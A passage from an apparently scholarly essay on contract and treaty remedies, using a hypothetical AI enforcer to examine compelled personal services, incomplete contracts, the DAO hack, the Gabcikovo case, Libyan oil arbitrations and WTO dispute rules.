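Damages should therefore be the default. A court may order a seller to hand over a house, because the buyer may have planned the next part of their life around it. But it should never order anyone to perform personal services, even if they agreed to that remedy. Dagan and Heller regard work as one of the projects that give people's lives meaning. An employee also has to cooperate personally in someone else's project, whereas a seller only has to deliver something.

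They say the law should not let the present self completely dominate the future one, even if new technology let people always foresee what they will want. They do not mean that the two selves are different people. By contrast, they say, some economic defences of damages depend on how much courts can find out about substitutes, which better data could change. If their argument is sound, free enforcement barely weakens it.

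The two burdens probably do not always differ in kind, though. A farmer whose wheat is already in the barn gives up little control over his life by delivering it, and paying £5,000 might disrupt his plans more. The difference seems to depend on how much of the promisor's time and attention the promised act takes, which is a great deal for a five-year job and very little for signing a deed.

Krawiec and Oman make a similar objection, using the example of a musician who has promised to play one concert. An order to perform would take one evening, while damages might bankrupt her. Collecting the damages might also require an order to reveal where her money is, which a court could enforce by contempt. They add that she could still change her mind by buying a release, and they think negotiating the price respects her autonomy at least as well as having a judge set it.

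This last point is only partly convincing. The promoter may refuse to release her, or may charge more because she badly wants to leave. A musician who has come to dread performing might have to pay far more than one who has a better offer for the evening, even though the promoter loses the same amount in both cases.

The philosopher Shiffrin, who thinks contract law should stay close to the morality of promising, rejects the starting point. In her view, a promise transfers to the promisee the right to decide whether the promisor performs, so a promisor who changes their mind is trying to use a right they have given away. Dagan and Heller reply that the law creates the power to make binding contracts and should design that power to serve people's autonomy, which does not require every contract to transfer that right. This is a good reason to let the law set limits, but people who value autonomy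 may still disagree about where to set them.

The ban also has a disadvantage for workers. An employee who could make an enforceable promise to stay for three years might get better pay or more training in return. The legal scholar Christopher Wonnell therefore calls the ban paternalistic. Dagan and Heller deny this because they do not assume that workers judge their own interests badly. They accept, however, that workers give up something for the freedom to leave.

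### Ordering a coach to coach

Krawiec and Oman would let courts order some people to work. Most American employees can leave at any time without breaking a contract, so these orders would mainly affect people hired for a fixed term, who tend to be executives, athletes and entertainers. A court would have to find damages inadequate, and the worker must have agreed explicitly to the remedy and had roughly equal bargaining power, for example because a lawyer or agent represented them. No order could last more than a year.

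Their main example is Gerry DiNardo, a football coach who left Vanderbilt University before his contract ended. Vanderbilt paid him a base salary of $100,000 a year, and his new employer, Louisiana State University, paid him $585,000. The trial court found it impossible to estimate how losing a head coach would affect ticket sales, donations and relations with former students. If Vanderbilt could have obtained an order compelling him to stay, DiNardo might well have used part of his extra salary to buy a release, and no judge would have had to assess the value of his coaching.

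Krawiec and Oman also expect employers to invest more in people who cannot simply leave. They attribute the American armed forces' spending on expensive training partly to the fact that a soldier who deserts can go to prison. This is plausible, though an army would have to train its soldiers anyway, since few recruits already know how to fight.

Some of their other evidence is weaker. They argue that courts are willing to force people to work together, since courts order employers to take back wrongly fired workers even after bitter strikes. But such an order compels only the employer, and the worker can usually still resign. Dagan and Heller distinguish the two sides for this reason. They would let a court make a large company keep an employee if the contract provided for it, because the company has no personal connection with its thousands of workers, but they would not let the company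 make the employee stay.

DiNardo's position seems to bear little resemblance to slavery. But Krawiec and Oman's proposal is acceptable largely because of its safeguards, and the one-year limit would make little sense if the court's time were the only concern.

### Intrusion and expense

When a court compels someone to work, it has to pay for supervision, and the supervision intrudes on the worker. Dagan and Heller treat the expense and the intrusion as separate reasons for refusing to enforce a clause that provides for specific performance. Krawiec and Oman answer the expense objection well, even without AI. American judges have supervised prisons and school districts for decades, and they can appoint outside experts and charge the parties for them. In professional sport, detailed statistics would soon reveal that a player had stopped trying. An AI enforcer would remove any remaining expense.

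Costless enforcement would not remove the intrusion of compelling a person to work, and might make it worse. Suppose that an enforcer makes Wagner sing for Lumley. A Victorian court could have heard evidence about whether she was singing badly on purpose, but would probably have learned little. This gave an unwilling worker some protection, because a court could not compel effort it could not measure. The enforcer could compare every performance with her best, monitor her rehearsals and sleep, and work out which threat would make her try harder. She would lose more control over her working life as the enforcer became better at preventing poor work.

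The philosopher R. M. Hare argued that slavery leads to misery because people can look far ahead, so an owner can control them by threatening punishment. Krawiec and Oman reply that most employment involves much more limited obligations and gives employers no such control. That is true of the employers they have in mind, but an enforcer that notices every lapse and always carries out its threats could control people more closely than any slaveholder, even if its mandate covered only a few hours a day.

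### The people through whom a state performs

A state cannot dread its work, and it has no single later self, because the government that keeps the gates shut may consist of entirely different people from the one that signed the treaty. Dagan and Heller suggest that a democratic government may deserve a power to end its contracts, because a nation changes its mind through elections. But that power would protect voters as a group, and the argument for it would apply even if machines did all the work.

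For the purposes of the personal-services rule, a state is more like the large company that has to keep an employee. But people ultimately have to carry out any order to a state, and what it demands of them varies a great deal.

If a treaty requires a state to pay $500 million, an official has to authorise the transfer, which takes a few minutes and is already part of her job. If she refuses, a colleague can do it, or the enforcer can move the money itself.

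If the state has promised to close a plant that makes banned weapons, most of the workers only have to stop working. Losing their jobs may hurt them far more than a day of forced labour would, but nobody makes them do anything. A few engineers are needed to shut the machinery down safely, and the state can look for others if they refuse.

Suppose a state has the only team able to dismantle its neighbour's damaged reactor, and promises to send the team for two years. If the engineers refuse to go, the state can keep its promise only by forcing them. The objection to compelled service then applies in full, and it is stronger than in DiNardo's case because the engineers never promised the neighbour anything. If the state pays compensation instead, the taxpayers who fund it made no promise either, but they lose only money, and the state can spread that loss across millions of people.

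A state can usually meet its duties without forcing anyone to work, because it can find substitutes by raising wages, training new staff or hiring foreigners. When a court supervises a prison, the officials in charge have to meet the court's standards, but an individual guard can still resign. An enforcer could preserve this freedom by directing its orders at the government and letting anyone resign, while the state paid to replace them. For the reactor, where there are no substitutes, that would mean accepting money or waiting until the state had trained another team.

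Soldiers are a harder case. A state that has promised to defend an ally may be able to perform only by sending troops, and most states can already imprison soldiers who refuse to go. The enforcer would need no new power over the soldiers, but it would make their government use the power it has. The government could no longer choose to break its promise rather than send conscripts to die. Conscripts, unlike volunteers, never agreed to serve, so the enforcer's mandate to uphold voluntary agreements gives it no claim on them.

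### When the enforcer opens the gates itself

The enforcer could avoid compelling anyone to work by copying *Lumley v Wagner*. It would leave the gates shut but stop the upstream state from using the stored water for its own crops or electricity. Keeping the water would then bring no profit. But a government that cared more about defiance than about crops might keep it anyway, just as Barry sat out his season, and the downstream fields would stay dry.

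If the enforcer opened the gates itself, the water would cross the border without the dam's operators having to do anything. On Dagan and Heller's reasoning, this is a much lighter burden than an order to act. They describe damages as making the promisor pay for someone else to perform, which is similar to the German method of having the act done at the debtor's expense.

An enforcer can perform in the promisor's place only where it does not matter who acts. Even if it could imitate Wagner's voice perfectly, Lumley's audience would not be hearing Wagner. If a state had promised to apologise, the enforcer could publish an apology in the president's name, but few people would believe the president had apologised.

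People may also try to stop the enforcer. If the upstream government posts soldiers around the gatehouse, the enforcer has to get past them, perhaps violently. That is coercion but not forced labour, just as bailiffs who evict a tenant do not put the tenant to work. The objection to it is the ordinary one to using force, and its strength depends on how much force the enforcer needs and whether anyone gets hurt.

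Acting without people also removes a safeguard. An engineer who sees families camping in the riverbed can refuse to open the gates, and a government that needs thousands of people to carry out an unjust order may find that too few will obey. If the enforcer operates the dam itself, nobody there has the chance to refuse. The upstream state would also lose control of a dam on its own territory, and that intrusion on the state would remain even if every operator were happy to step aside.

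## Unforeseen circumstances and badly written promises

The river treaty has no terms for an earthquake that cracks the dam, or for a drought worse than any on record. Economists call such an agreement an incomplete contract because its terms do not settle what each party owes in every possible situation. Almost every long contract is incomplete. When a court awards money instead of compelling performance, it also limits the harm a gap in the terms can do. An enforcer that always compels performance has to decide what the promise requires in a situation the parties never considered.

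### Why contracts have gaps

Parties cannot predict every event that might upset a contract. Even when they can predict an event, the right response may be too complicated to write down, as Sklaroff explains in *Smart Contracts and the Cost of Inflexibility* (2017). Precise terms take time to research and negotiate, and may turn out to be wrong. Vague terms are cheap to write but can lead to an expensive lawsuit. A firm that hires a sales agent therefore often asks for "commercially reasonable efforts" instead of listing everything the agent must do, and leaves a court to decide later whether the agent did enough.

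Free enforcement would probably encourage vaguer contracts, because the parties have less reason to spend weeks negotiating details if an enforcer can settle any dispute at once and at no cost. AI could also have the opposite effect by making precise drafting cheaper. But *Book-Smart, Not Street-Smart* (Levy, 2017) points out that people sometimes write vague terms on purpose, or choose not to enforce terms they could enforce. For example, two governments may avoid specifying who goes short of water in a drought because they would never have signed an agreement if they had tried to settle that question.

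### Hardship after a sale

English courts can soften the effect of a gap in a contract through their choice of remedy. In *Patel v Ali* (1984), a couple had agreed in 1979 to sell their house, but the husband's bankruptcy delayed the sale. His wife was then 23, spoke little English and had one child. Over the next four years, according to Quimbee's *Patel v. Ali*, she developed bone cancer, lost her right leg, had two more children, and coped alone while her husband spent about a year in prison. She relied on neighbours and a sister nearby.

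The buyers obtained an order for specific performance, and Mrs Ali appealed. Goulding J, who had ordered VIP to keep supplying petrol to Sky, decided in her favour. According to LawTeacher's *Patel v Ali* (2019), the court held that forcing the sale would cause her hardship amounting to injustice, and awarded the buyers damages instead.

The contract had no term about illness, and the judge did not add one. Mrs Ali was still bound by it and had to pay for breaking it. The judge refused to order performance because of what it would do to her, and that reason would apply equally if enforcement were free. Enforcement cost and the adequacy of damages do not explain the refusal, since this was an ordinary sale of a house.

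Judges rarely refuse to enforce a sale because of later hardship. In Estates Gazette's *Shah and another v Greening and another*, a couple agreed in May 2014 to sell their house for £500,000, and the husband died the next month. His widow became too depressed to work and asked the buyers to release her. They refused, and the court ordered the sale. It required "extraordinary and persuasive circumstances" because people who contract to sell a house normally accept the risk of misfortune before completion. The couple had planned to move anyway, and she had rent from a flat, a life insurance payment and most of the £500,000 to come.

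An AI enforcer could apply this test, and might predict better than a judge how a move would affect Mrs Ali. But someone would have to give it discretion to refuse to enforce a promise, because a mandate to make people keep their agreements does not obviously include that discretion.

### When a treaty stops binding

International law has three main rules for states whose circumstances change. Two are in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The third is in the articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, completed in 2001.

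Article 61 of the Convention lets a state end a treaty if it cannot perform because something indispensable to the treaty has permanently disappeared. If the impossibility is temporary, the state may only suspend the treaty.

Article 62 covers a fundamental change of circumstances. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the original circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform what they still have to do. A state cannot use this rule to escape a treaty that fixes a boundary.

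Under article 25 of the Commission's articles, necessity excuses a breach if the breach is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger. The breach must also not seriously harm an essential interest of the other state or of the international community. The treaty stays in force, so the state must perform again once the danger passes, and it may still owe compensation.

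A state cannot rely on article 61 or 62 if its own breach caused the problem, and cannot plead necessity if it contributed to the danger.

### The dams on the Danube

Hungary tried all three arguments in the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Gabcikovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary / Slovakia)* (1997). In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed to build dams on the Danube as a joint investment, at Gabčíkovo in Slovakia and Nagymaros in Hungary. Hungary stopped work in 1989 because it feared environmental damage, and later abandoned its part of the project. In May 1992 it announced that it was ending the treaty. That October Czechoslovakia began operating a substitute called Variant C, which dammed the river on Czechoslovak territory and diverted most of its water.

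The Court rejected Hungary's plea of necessity. It accepted that Hungary had an essential interest in its environment, but found that the dangers Hungary described were uncertain and mostly distant in 1989, that Hungary had other ways of dealing with them, and that it had helped to bring the situation about.

Hungary argued that performance had become impossible because the treaty's essential object, a joint investment compatible with protecting the environment, had disappeared. The Court answered that the treaty let the two states adjust the project, and that if joint operation had become impossible, it was because Hungary had not done most of its share of the work.

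Hungary also relied on the end of communism, the project's falling profitability, and advances in environmental knowledge and law. The Court found that the political system was not an essential basis of the agreement to build dams and that profitability had not fallen far enough to transform the parties' obligations. It also found that new environmental knowledge was not completely unforeseen and that the treaty's provisions could accommodate it.

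Both states had asked for something close to specific performance. Hungary wanted Slovakia, which had inherited the treaty, to return the Danube to its old course, and Slovakia wanted Hungary to resume performing the treaty. The Court ordered neither. It held that both had acted unlawfully and that the treaty was still in force, but that Hungary no longer had to build the Nagymaros dam. Variant C could stay if the two states ran it jointly and shared the benefits. They had to negotiate the details in good faith, and either could return to the Court if they failed to agree within six months. Slovakia returned in 1998, talks resumed, and Slovakia dropped its request in 2017.

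An enforcer that compelled performance in 1989 would have made Hungary finish a dam that the Court found unnecessary eight years later. Slovakia could reply that the dam became unnecessary only because Hungary's breach had led to Variant C.

Strict rules on when a state may break a treaty do less harm when enforcement is weak. A government that finds a treaty intolerable can break it and face the consequences, as Hungary did, so the law does not have to identify every case in which breach is justified. A perfect enforcer would remove that option and, under the same rules, force some states to do things they would refuse to do today.

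Better prediction would also change how the rules apply. The Court said that even a distant danger could count as imminent if it was certain enough to happen. Hungary's plea of necessity might have succeeded if a superintelligent system could have established in 1989 what the dams would do to the country's drinking water by 2030. But if states had such forecasts when they signed a treaty, they could less often claim under article 62 that a change was unforeseen.

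### The DAO

Sometimes a contract does cover the situation, but its terms produce a result the parties never wanted. This happened in 2016 to The DAO, an investment fund made up of smart contracts, which are programs that carry out transactions automatically when set conditions are met. The fund ran on Ethereum, a network of computers that keep a shared ledger, and investors bought its tokens with ether, the network's currency. Investors could withdraw their share, but the program sent the ether before reducing their recorded balance. On 17 June someone exploited this by repeatedly requesting further payments before the program had recorded the first.

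Whoever took ether from The DAO's fund got about a third of it, which O'Hara (2017), in *Smart Contracts*, puts at $55 million. The network had run the code exactly as written. The DAO's website said that the code took priority over any explanation of it in English, so whoever took the ether could argue that they had broken no term of the contract.

No authority could return the money. According to Fortune (2016), a group of friendly hackers tried to take it back and partly succeeded. A complete reversal needed a hard fork, a change to the network's software that would rewrite the ledger. In *To fork or not to fork*, Wilcke (2016) told users that for the Ethereum Foundation "no decision is the right one" and that neither the foundation nor any other single body could decide for them.

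The fork took place on 20 July. Buterin (2016) reported in *Hard Fork Completed* that the fork moved about 12 million ether, including ether the friendly hackers had secured, into a contract that paid investors back. About 85 per cent of miners, whose computers maintained the ledger, followed the new version. Some users kept the old ledger running as a separate network, Ethereum Classic, and declared it "truly free from censorship, fraud or third party interference".

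According to Value The Markets' *Remembering The DAO Hack*, opponents of the fork held that "code is law" and that reversing transactions defeated the purpose of a ledger that needs no trusted authority. Supporters thought it wrong to let a thief keep a fortune because of a technical mistake. Some opponents also complained of conflicts of interest. Buterin's *Onward from the Hard Fork* (2016) cites, as one measure of support, a poll that weighted votes by ether holdings, so investors who stood to get their money back could vote for the fork.

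The supporters seem right about the result, since hardly anyone can have meant to let one investor withdraw the same share repeatedly. But the opponents had a fair complaint about the process, because they had joined a system that was supposed to be impossible to override and found that a large enough majority could override it. An AI enforcer would raise the same problem. A disastrous term could be corrected only if some group could overrule the enforcer, and the weaker party to a treaty would then have to worry about who belongs to that group.

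### The cost of inflexibility

Sklaroff mainly argues that smart contracts remove two useful kinds of flexibility. The parties cannot use vague standards, because code needs exact instructions, and they cannot easily relax the terms later. Suppose a supplier sends poor goods and wants to make up for it by giving the customer 60 extra days to pay. A phone call may be enough under an ordinary contract, but with a smart contract they would have to write a new one or have included the option at the start. In *Smart Contract Templates*, Clack and Bakshi (2016) give similar examples from banking, such as letting a client defer interest payments. Tamper-proof code would prevent such changes unless someone had written every variation in advance.

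Even firms that promote smart contracts sometimes rely on ordinary ones. Ripple and R3, two blockchain companies, signed an ordinary contract in which R3 promised to help with Ripple's product. In return, R3 got an option to buy 5 billion of Ripple's XRP tokens at $0.0085 each. The price then rose to about $0.20, which made the option worth roughly $1 billion, and the companies sued each other over whether R3 had done enough to keep the option. A smart contract could have transferred the tokens immediately, but it could hardly have settled whether R3 had helped enough.

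An AI enforcer would not have all these faults. It could understand "commercially reasonable efforts" and learn about a phone call that changed the deadline. It should act only when the promisee asks, so that a government can still overlook a late release without signing a new treaty. *The Law and Legality of Smart Contracts* (2017) calls a smart contract strong or weak according to how hard it is to revoke or change. By that measure, an agreement backed by an all-powerful enforcer would be weak as long as the parties could agree to release each other, but extremely strong against one party trying to get out alone.

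A superintelligent enforcer would also be good at correcting drafting mistakes. In the High Court of Justice's *Quick Property Sale Limited v Oladotun Olakunle Solaja & Anor* (2025), a couple whose bank had repossessed their home agreed to sell it to a property company for £436,000. Everyone expected them to use the £231,000 deposit to pay off the mortgage and get the house back, so that they could hand it over. But the written contract required their solicitor to hold the deposit until completion, so the couple could not use the money they needed to recover the house.

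The judge refused to order the sale. English law requires a contract for land to include in writing everything the parties have expressly agreed, and this contract was also impossible to perform. The couple had a further defence because an agent had used undue influence on them. An enforcer could have learned from the emails what both sides intended for the deposit. As with the Sheffield lease, though, such evidence helps only if the parties shared an intention.

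### A drought nobody imagined

Suppose that the river treaty requires the upstream state to release 500 million cubic metres of water each summer. The reservoir has always held about 1,000 million by July, so the release normally takes about half the water. In the nineteenth year, after three winters with almost no rain, it holds 550 million. The upstream capital needs 150 million to last the six months until rain is likely, and the downstream towns need 100 million.

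An enforcer that applies the text would release 500 and leave 50, which the capital would use up in two months. If anyone had raised this during the negotiations, the upstream government would have refused to sign. The downstream government wanted irrigation and did not want its neighbour's capital to run dry, so it would probably have accepted an exception in exchange for a slightly lower price.

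The states could still bargain, but a downstream government that can insist on the release could demand almost any price for a city's drinking water. The upstream state might do better to plead necessity. Drinking water is clearly an essential interest, so the state could keep 150 and release 400 if it had no other source and had not wasted water earlier. This would supply the capital but leave upstream farms with nothing, and it would not settle who should bear the loss from the missing 100.

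An enforcer that tried to work out what the parties would have agreed to would find several plausible rules.

| Rule for the drought | Released downstream | Kept upstream |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the text | 500 | 50 |
| Supply the upstream capital, then release the rest | 400 | 150 |
| Keep the usual half shares | 275 | 275 |
| Supply drinking water on both sides, then halve the rest | 250 | 300 |

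Which of these the original governments would have chosen is partly a factual question, and a superintelligent system might know a great deal about the people who negotiated the treaty. But their choice would have depended on the other terms of the deal. They might have accepted 400 at one price and 250 at another, or conceded on the drought in return for fishing rights. So even perfect knowledge of the negotiators might not identify a single answer. The enforcer could instead ask what reasonable governments would have agreed to, but then it would have to decide what is reasonable.

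If the enforcer chose 250 million cubic metres over 400 million, farmers on one side of the border would lose 150 million cubic metres of water to farmers on the other side. Governments that make decisions like this answer to at least some of the people affected, but the enforcer would be making policy without answering to anyone. It would also be enforcing terms that nobody had signed.

### Who should fill the gap

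The enforcer could return the question to the two governments, as the Court did with the Danube. They know what they need, and any answer they agree on is their own. But they may not agree, and delay benefits whichever state is better off without an agreement. While Hungary and Slovakia negotiated, Variant C continued to generate electricity for Slovakia. The enforcer could make ministers attend a meeting and perhaps detect stalling, but it could not force an agreement without dictating its terms.

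The enforcer could make delay less attractive, though. In the drought it might release 100 for the downstream towns, reserve 150 for the upstream capital, and stop either state from using the other 300 for two weeks. Both would then have reason to settle before their crops died. This temporary arrangement is a minor policy decision, so the treaty should specify it in advance, along with arbitrators to decide the matter if the states haven't settled within two weeks.

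The states could also agree on rules of interpretation, and *Treaty-Following AI* considers two ways to do this for its AI agents. The agents could apply the Vienna Convention's general rules, which look to the ordinary meaning of the words in context and to the treaty's object and purpose. Or the states could write special rules into the treaty and set up their own body to settle disputes. General rules help when the words are unclear, but there is little doubt about what "500 million cubic metres each summer" means. The hard question in the drought is whether the states should have to follow those words.

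The treaty might deal with that through a special rule that in any exceptional shortage drinking water comes first and the states share the rest equally, which would produce the last row of the table. Neither state would have foreseen this drought, but both would have agreed to the method, so the enforcer would have a much better claim to be carrying out their agreement. Rules like this still leave some gaps, such as what to do if the reservoir is full but poisoned. A broader rule would cover more events but leave more to the enforcer's judgment. The enforcer could decide almost anything about the river if the treaty required it to do whatever was fair in the circumstances.

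The enforcer could also suspend part of the duty and make the upstream state pay for the water it keeps, much as the court in *Patel v Ali* let the seller keep her home and awarded the buyers damages. Having to pay for every litre would discourage governments from inventing emergencies. This approach also limits the enforcer to deciding when not to compel a duty, rather than letting it invent and compel a new one. But money cannot replace the downstream towns' drinking water, so the suspension should not extend to the 100 they need. Full compensation would also make the upstream state bear the whole cost of a drought that neither side caused. Splitting that cost might be fairer, though the states should decide this themselves when they write the treaty.

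For a single summer of severe drought, partial suspension with compensation seems the best default if the treaty has no rule for it. It works much less well if the drought is permanent, because an enforcer that suspended part of the duty every July for the remaining eleven years would in effect have written a new treaty. In that case, the governments should renegotiate, or one of them should leave if the treaty has an exit clause.

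## What international law orders when a state breaks its promise

Suppose there is no drought, and the upstream government keeps the gates shut because it wants the water. International law requires it to open them, even if it offers to pay for the water instead. The law between states already formally ranks performance ahead of money, but tribunals have seldom ordered an unwilling state to perform. The treaties that give tribunals the most power over states often let the state pay instead, or limit the penalty for refusing.

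### Restitution first, compensation second

The ranking goes back to a dispute over a nitrate factory at Chorzów, in Upper Silesia, which Poland had taken over from two German companies. Germany sued in 1927 in the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice. TransLex, a University of Cologne collection of legal texts, reproduces the passage in which the Court said that a state that breaks the law should undo the effects as completely as it can and restore the situation that would probably have existed otherwise. A state that has taken something unlawfully must give it back or, if that is impossible, pay what it is worth. The Court also thought it would be wrong for an unlawful taking to cost a state no more than a lawful one.

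Mendelson (1985), in *Compensation for Expropriation*, calls this passage obiter dicta, meaning remarks the decision did not depend on. By 1928 Germany was asking for money instead of the factory, so the best-known authority for restitution did not result in restitution.

The United Nations' *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) turn the principle into a series of duties. Under article 29, a state that has broken an obligation still has to perform it. Article 30 requires the state to stop any continuing breach. Article 35 requires restitution, which means re-establishing the situation that existed before the wrongful act, unless this is materially impossible or the burden would be "out of all proportion" to the benefit of restitution over compensation. Article 36 requires compensation for any damage that restitution does not make good.

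If the gates have been shut for three weeks in July, article 30 requires the upstream state to open them now, and article 29 requires it to keep releasing water in every remaining summer. Article 35 requires restitution, which means sending the water it withheld if that water is still in the reservoir. Together, these three duties amount to specific performance. Under article 36, the upstream state must also pay for harm that late water can't undo, such as dead crops. Article 43 lets the downstream state choose compensation instead of restitution, much like the choice Schwartz proposed for promisees under contracts.

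These rules have less authority than a treaty. Posner and Sykes (2011), in *Efficient Breach of International Law*, point out that states never formally accepted the articles and that few international courts outside trade and investment have said much about remedies. A treaty's own rules on remedies override the articles, and several important treaties have such rules.

The International Court of Justice sometimes orders a state to act. In May 1980 it ordered Iran to release the American diplomats and other hostages it was holding in Tehran. Iran released them eight months later, after making a deal with the United States. The UN Charter lets the Security Council enforce the Court's judgments, but the Council has never used that power, and any of its five permanent members can veto its use.

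### Companies that wanted their oilfields back

The fullest arguments about compelling a state to perform come from disputes with foreign oil companies. Libya nationalised several companies' concessions in the early 1970s, and three arbitrators ruled separately on whether the companies could have them back.

TransLex's *Texaco Overseas Petroleum Company v. The Government of the Libyan Arab Republic* (1977) concerns fourteen concessions that Libya had granted to two American companies for at least fifty years. Libya had promised not to change the companies' rights without their consent. Libya took 51 per cent of the business in 1973 and the rest in 1974, then refused to take part in the arbitration. The sole arbitrator, the French law professor René-Jean Dupuy, accepted that states have a right to nationalise. But he held that a state can also bind itself, and that a binding commitment is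 "a manifestation of such sovereignty". A state therefore cannot use its sovereignty as an excuse for breaking such a commitment.

Dupuy ordered Libya to perform the concessions. Libya did not, and later that year the companies settled for crude oil worth $152 million.

In the other two cases, brought by BP and the American company LIAMCO, the arbitrators refused restitution. A later tribunal at ICSID, the World Bank's centre for settling investment disputes, reviewed all three awards in *Occidental v Ecuador* (2007). According to that review, the BP arbitrator held that a company whose concession a state has finally nationalised can claim only damages. He relied partly on "the governing principle of English and American contract law", so the common-law preference for money influenced a decision about international law. The LIAMCO arbitrator quoted a 1953 treatise, which said that compelling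 a state to make restitution is impossible and would be "an intolerable interference in the internal sovereignty of States".

Occidental, an American oil company, had a contract to produce oil from Block 15, a field in the Ecuadorian Amazon. Ecuador ended the contract in 2006. Occidental asked the tribunal to order Ecuador to return the field or, failing that, to pay compensation. While the case was pending, it also asked for 60 days' notice before Ecuador let any other company run the field, because a transfer would make it almost impossible to get the field back.

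The tribunal refused even to order notice of any transfer, mainly because it found that Occidental had no right to get the field back, so notice would protect nothing. It held that if a state has used its sovereign powers to end a contract, specific performance "must be deemed legally impossible". It added that reinstating the company would interfere with Ecuador's sovereignty out of proportion to what the company would gain compared with compensation. It also found no sign that Ecuador planned a transfer, and thought money could make up for one. The tribunal considered *Texaco* unusual because Libya had not appeared to explain why restitution was impossible.

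The tribunal was giving a preliminary view, and its treatment of article 35 is not entirely reliable. It quoted the exception as covering a burden "out of proportion" to the benefits, but the text the United Nations adopted reads "out of all proportion", which is harder to satisfy. The missing word may not have affected the result, since the tribunal had already decided that restitution was legally impossible. Occidental eventually won damages, which italaw's *Occidental Petroleum Corporation and Occidental Exploration and Production Company* lists as $1.769 billion. A review committee later cut them to about $1.06 billion.

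These decisions use "impossible" in several senses. Even an AI enforcer could not return a painting that an army has burned. An oilfield is still there, so an arbitrator who says that nobody can make the state hand it over is describing weak enforcement, which the enforcer would remove. The treatise quoted in *LIAMCO* also makes a moral objection, because something that could never happen would not need to be called intolerable. *Occidental* relies almost entirely on this moral objection, and calling restitution "legally impossible" makes a judgment about what states should have to bear sound like a fact about what they can do. Arbitrators did not have to decide how much compulsion was too much while nobody could compel a state, and free enforcement makes that decision harder to avoid.

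It is also uncertain how much of this reasoning applies between states. Occidental was a company that wanted oil revenue, and the tribunal weighed its claim against Ecuador's right to control its natural resources. In the river treaty both parties are sovereign, and the downstream state wants the water for its people. The upstream state could still claim the dam and reservoir as its own, but its neighbour has a public interest to weigh against that claim.

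### What other countries' courts must enforce

Most investment awards have value because courts in other countries will enforce them. Article 53 of the treaty that created ICSID requires the parties to comply with the whole award, while article 54 requires every member country to enforce "the pecuniary obligations" in it as if its own courts had imposed them. Article 55 preserves the rules that protect some state property, such as embassies, from seizure.

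Suppose a tribunal had ordered Ecuador to return Block 15 and pay $100 million for lost production. Occidental could have taken the award to a court in London or Paris and asked it to seize $100 million worth of Ecuador's commercial assets. Article 54 would not have required either court to enforce the return of the oilfield. Ecuador would still have had to return it under article 53, but Occidental would have had nobody to enforce that duty.

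Orders that cover only the period before a final award are weaker still. IISD's *Ecuador defies provisional measures in dispute with French oil company* reports that a tribunal told Ecuador it had an international obligation to obey such an order. The tribunal named no penalty and said only that it "would have to take a serious view" of disobedience.

Some treaties let the state choose to pay instead. The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) allowed a tribunal to order the return of an investor's property, but any such order had to let the state pay damages and interest in place of returning it. The states themselves thus wrote a liability rule into the treaty. An AI enforcer that respected the agreement would have to accept the money, even if it could easily return the property.

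By contrast, article 54 gives the state no such choice. It limits what foreign courts have to do, but article 53 still requires the state to comply in full. An enforcer assigned to make states keep their agreements could therefore make Ecuador return the field without going beyond the treaty, even though the treaty's drafters required courts to enforce only payments.

### Can a state buy its way out of trade rules?

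The World Trade Organization (WTO) has the most elaborate system of remedies between states. A member that loses a case has to bring its law into line with its obligations within a "reasonable period". If it does not, it can agree on compensation with the winner, usually lower tariffs on other goods. If they cannot agree, the winner may ask permission to retaliate by withdrawing trade concessions worth no more than the continuing harm. Under Article 22 of the dispute settlement rules, both compensation and retaliation are temporary, and neither is preferable to full compliance.

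The rules require a state to end a violation but not to compensate for the harm it has already done. If an illegal tariff costs a neighbour's exporters $50 million a year and the case takes three years, the losing state can remove the tariff at the end and owe nothing for the $150 million of harm. Posner and Sykes call this a "free pass". It falls far short of the Chorzów standard, which requires a state to wipe out all the consequences of its breach.

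In 1996 Judith Bello, a former US trade official, argued that WTO rules are not binding in the usual sense, because the organisation has no prison or police and a member that loses a case can comply, compensate or accept retaliation. The trade lawyer John Jackson replied in 1997 that the rules require a losing member to comply. He pointed out that they make retaliation temporary and keep a case under review until the member complies. They also expressly exempt members from having to withdraw measures that harm others without breaking any rule, an exemption that would make little sense if there were no duty to withdraw measures that do break the rules.

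Jackson has the better reading of the text. Bello's argument is stronger as a description of how governments can behave, and it depends heavily on the lack of enforcement. If an AI enforcer could make the losing member comply, the WTO's lack of police would no longer matter. Anyone who still thought that members could pay instead of complying would have to show that the members had agreed to that choice.

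Schwartz and Sykes (2002), in *The Economic Structure of Renegotiation and Dispute Resolution in the WTO/GATT System*, treat trade agreements as contracts between politicians, who value them for the political support they bring. A promise to keep a tariff low may later lose one government more support than it gains the others, and all of them would then do better if that government could get out of the promise. Before the WTO began work in 1995, governments could retaliate against each other with no outside limit, and they argue that this retaliation eventually became excessive. The WTO introduced arbitrators who cap it. Schwartz and Sykes conclude that governments created formal sanctions mainly to lower the penalty for breach.

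They find the same pattern in the rules for renegotiating tariffs. A member that wants to raise a tariff it promised to keep low must first offer the others something in return. If the others refuse, it may raise the tariff anyway, and they may withdraw equivalent concessions. No single member can veto the change, so this is a liability rule.

The cap on retaliation is good evidence for their view that a state may pay instead of complying, since a system designed only to secure compliance would let penalties rise until the losing state complied. But governments might also want a cap for other reasons, such as fear that two large economies would drag the rest into a trade war. The word "temporary" also fits badly with a permanent right to pay.

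"Efficient" also means something weaker here than it did in the dry summer example, where the water saved more crops and generated more power by staying where it was. In the trade example, a breach can be efficient because one government gains more votes than the other loses, even if the breach makes the people of both countries poorer. Schwartz and Sykes acknowledge that they are measuring the welfare of officials.

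### Efficient breach between states

Posner and Sykes extend the argument to international law as a whole. They see a treaty as a bargain between officials that has no moral force merely because it is law, and they think a state should be able to break it if it compensates the other parties for their losses. Their best explanation of the articles on state responsibility is that states have an implicit option to perform or pay reparations.

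One of Posner and Sykes's examples is the European ban on beef from hormone-treated cattle. WTO judges found the ban illegal, but it was popular in Europe, and European governments kept it for years while the United States and Canada retaliated. By 2009 the parties were reportedly settling the dispute by letting Europe keep the ban in return for importing more hormone-free beef. Posner and Sykes think European officials may well have gained more from the ban than officials abroad lost. *A Renegotiation Perspective on Transatlantic Trade Disputes* similarly treats defiance of WTO rulings as a way of renegotiating agreements that could not anticipate everything.

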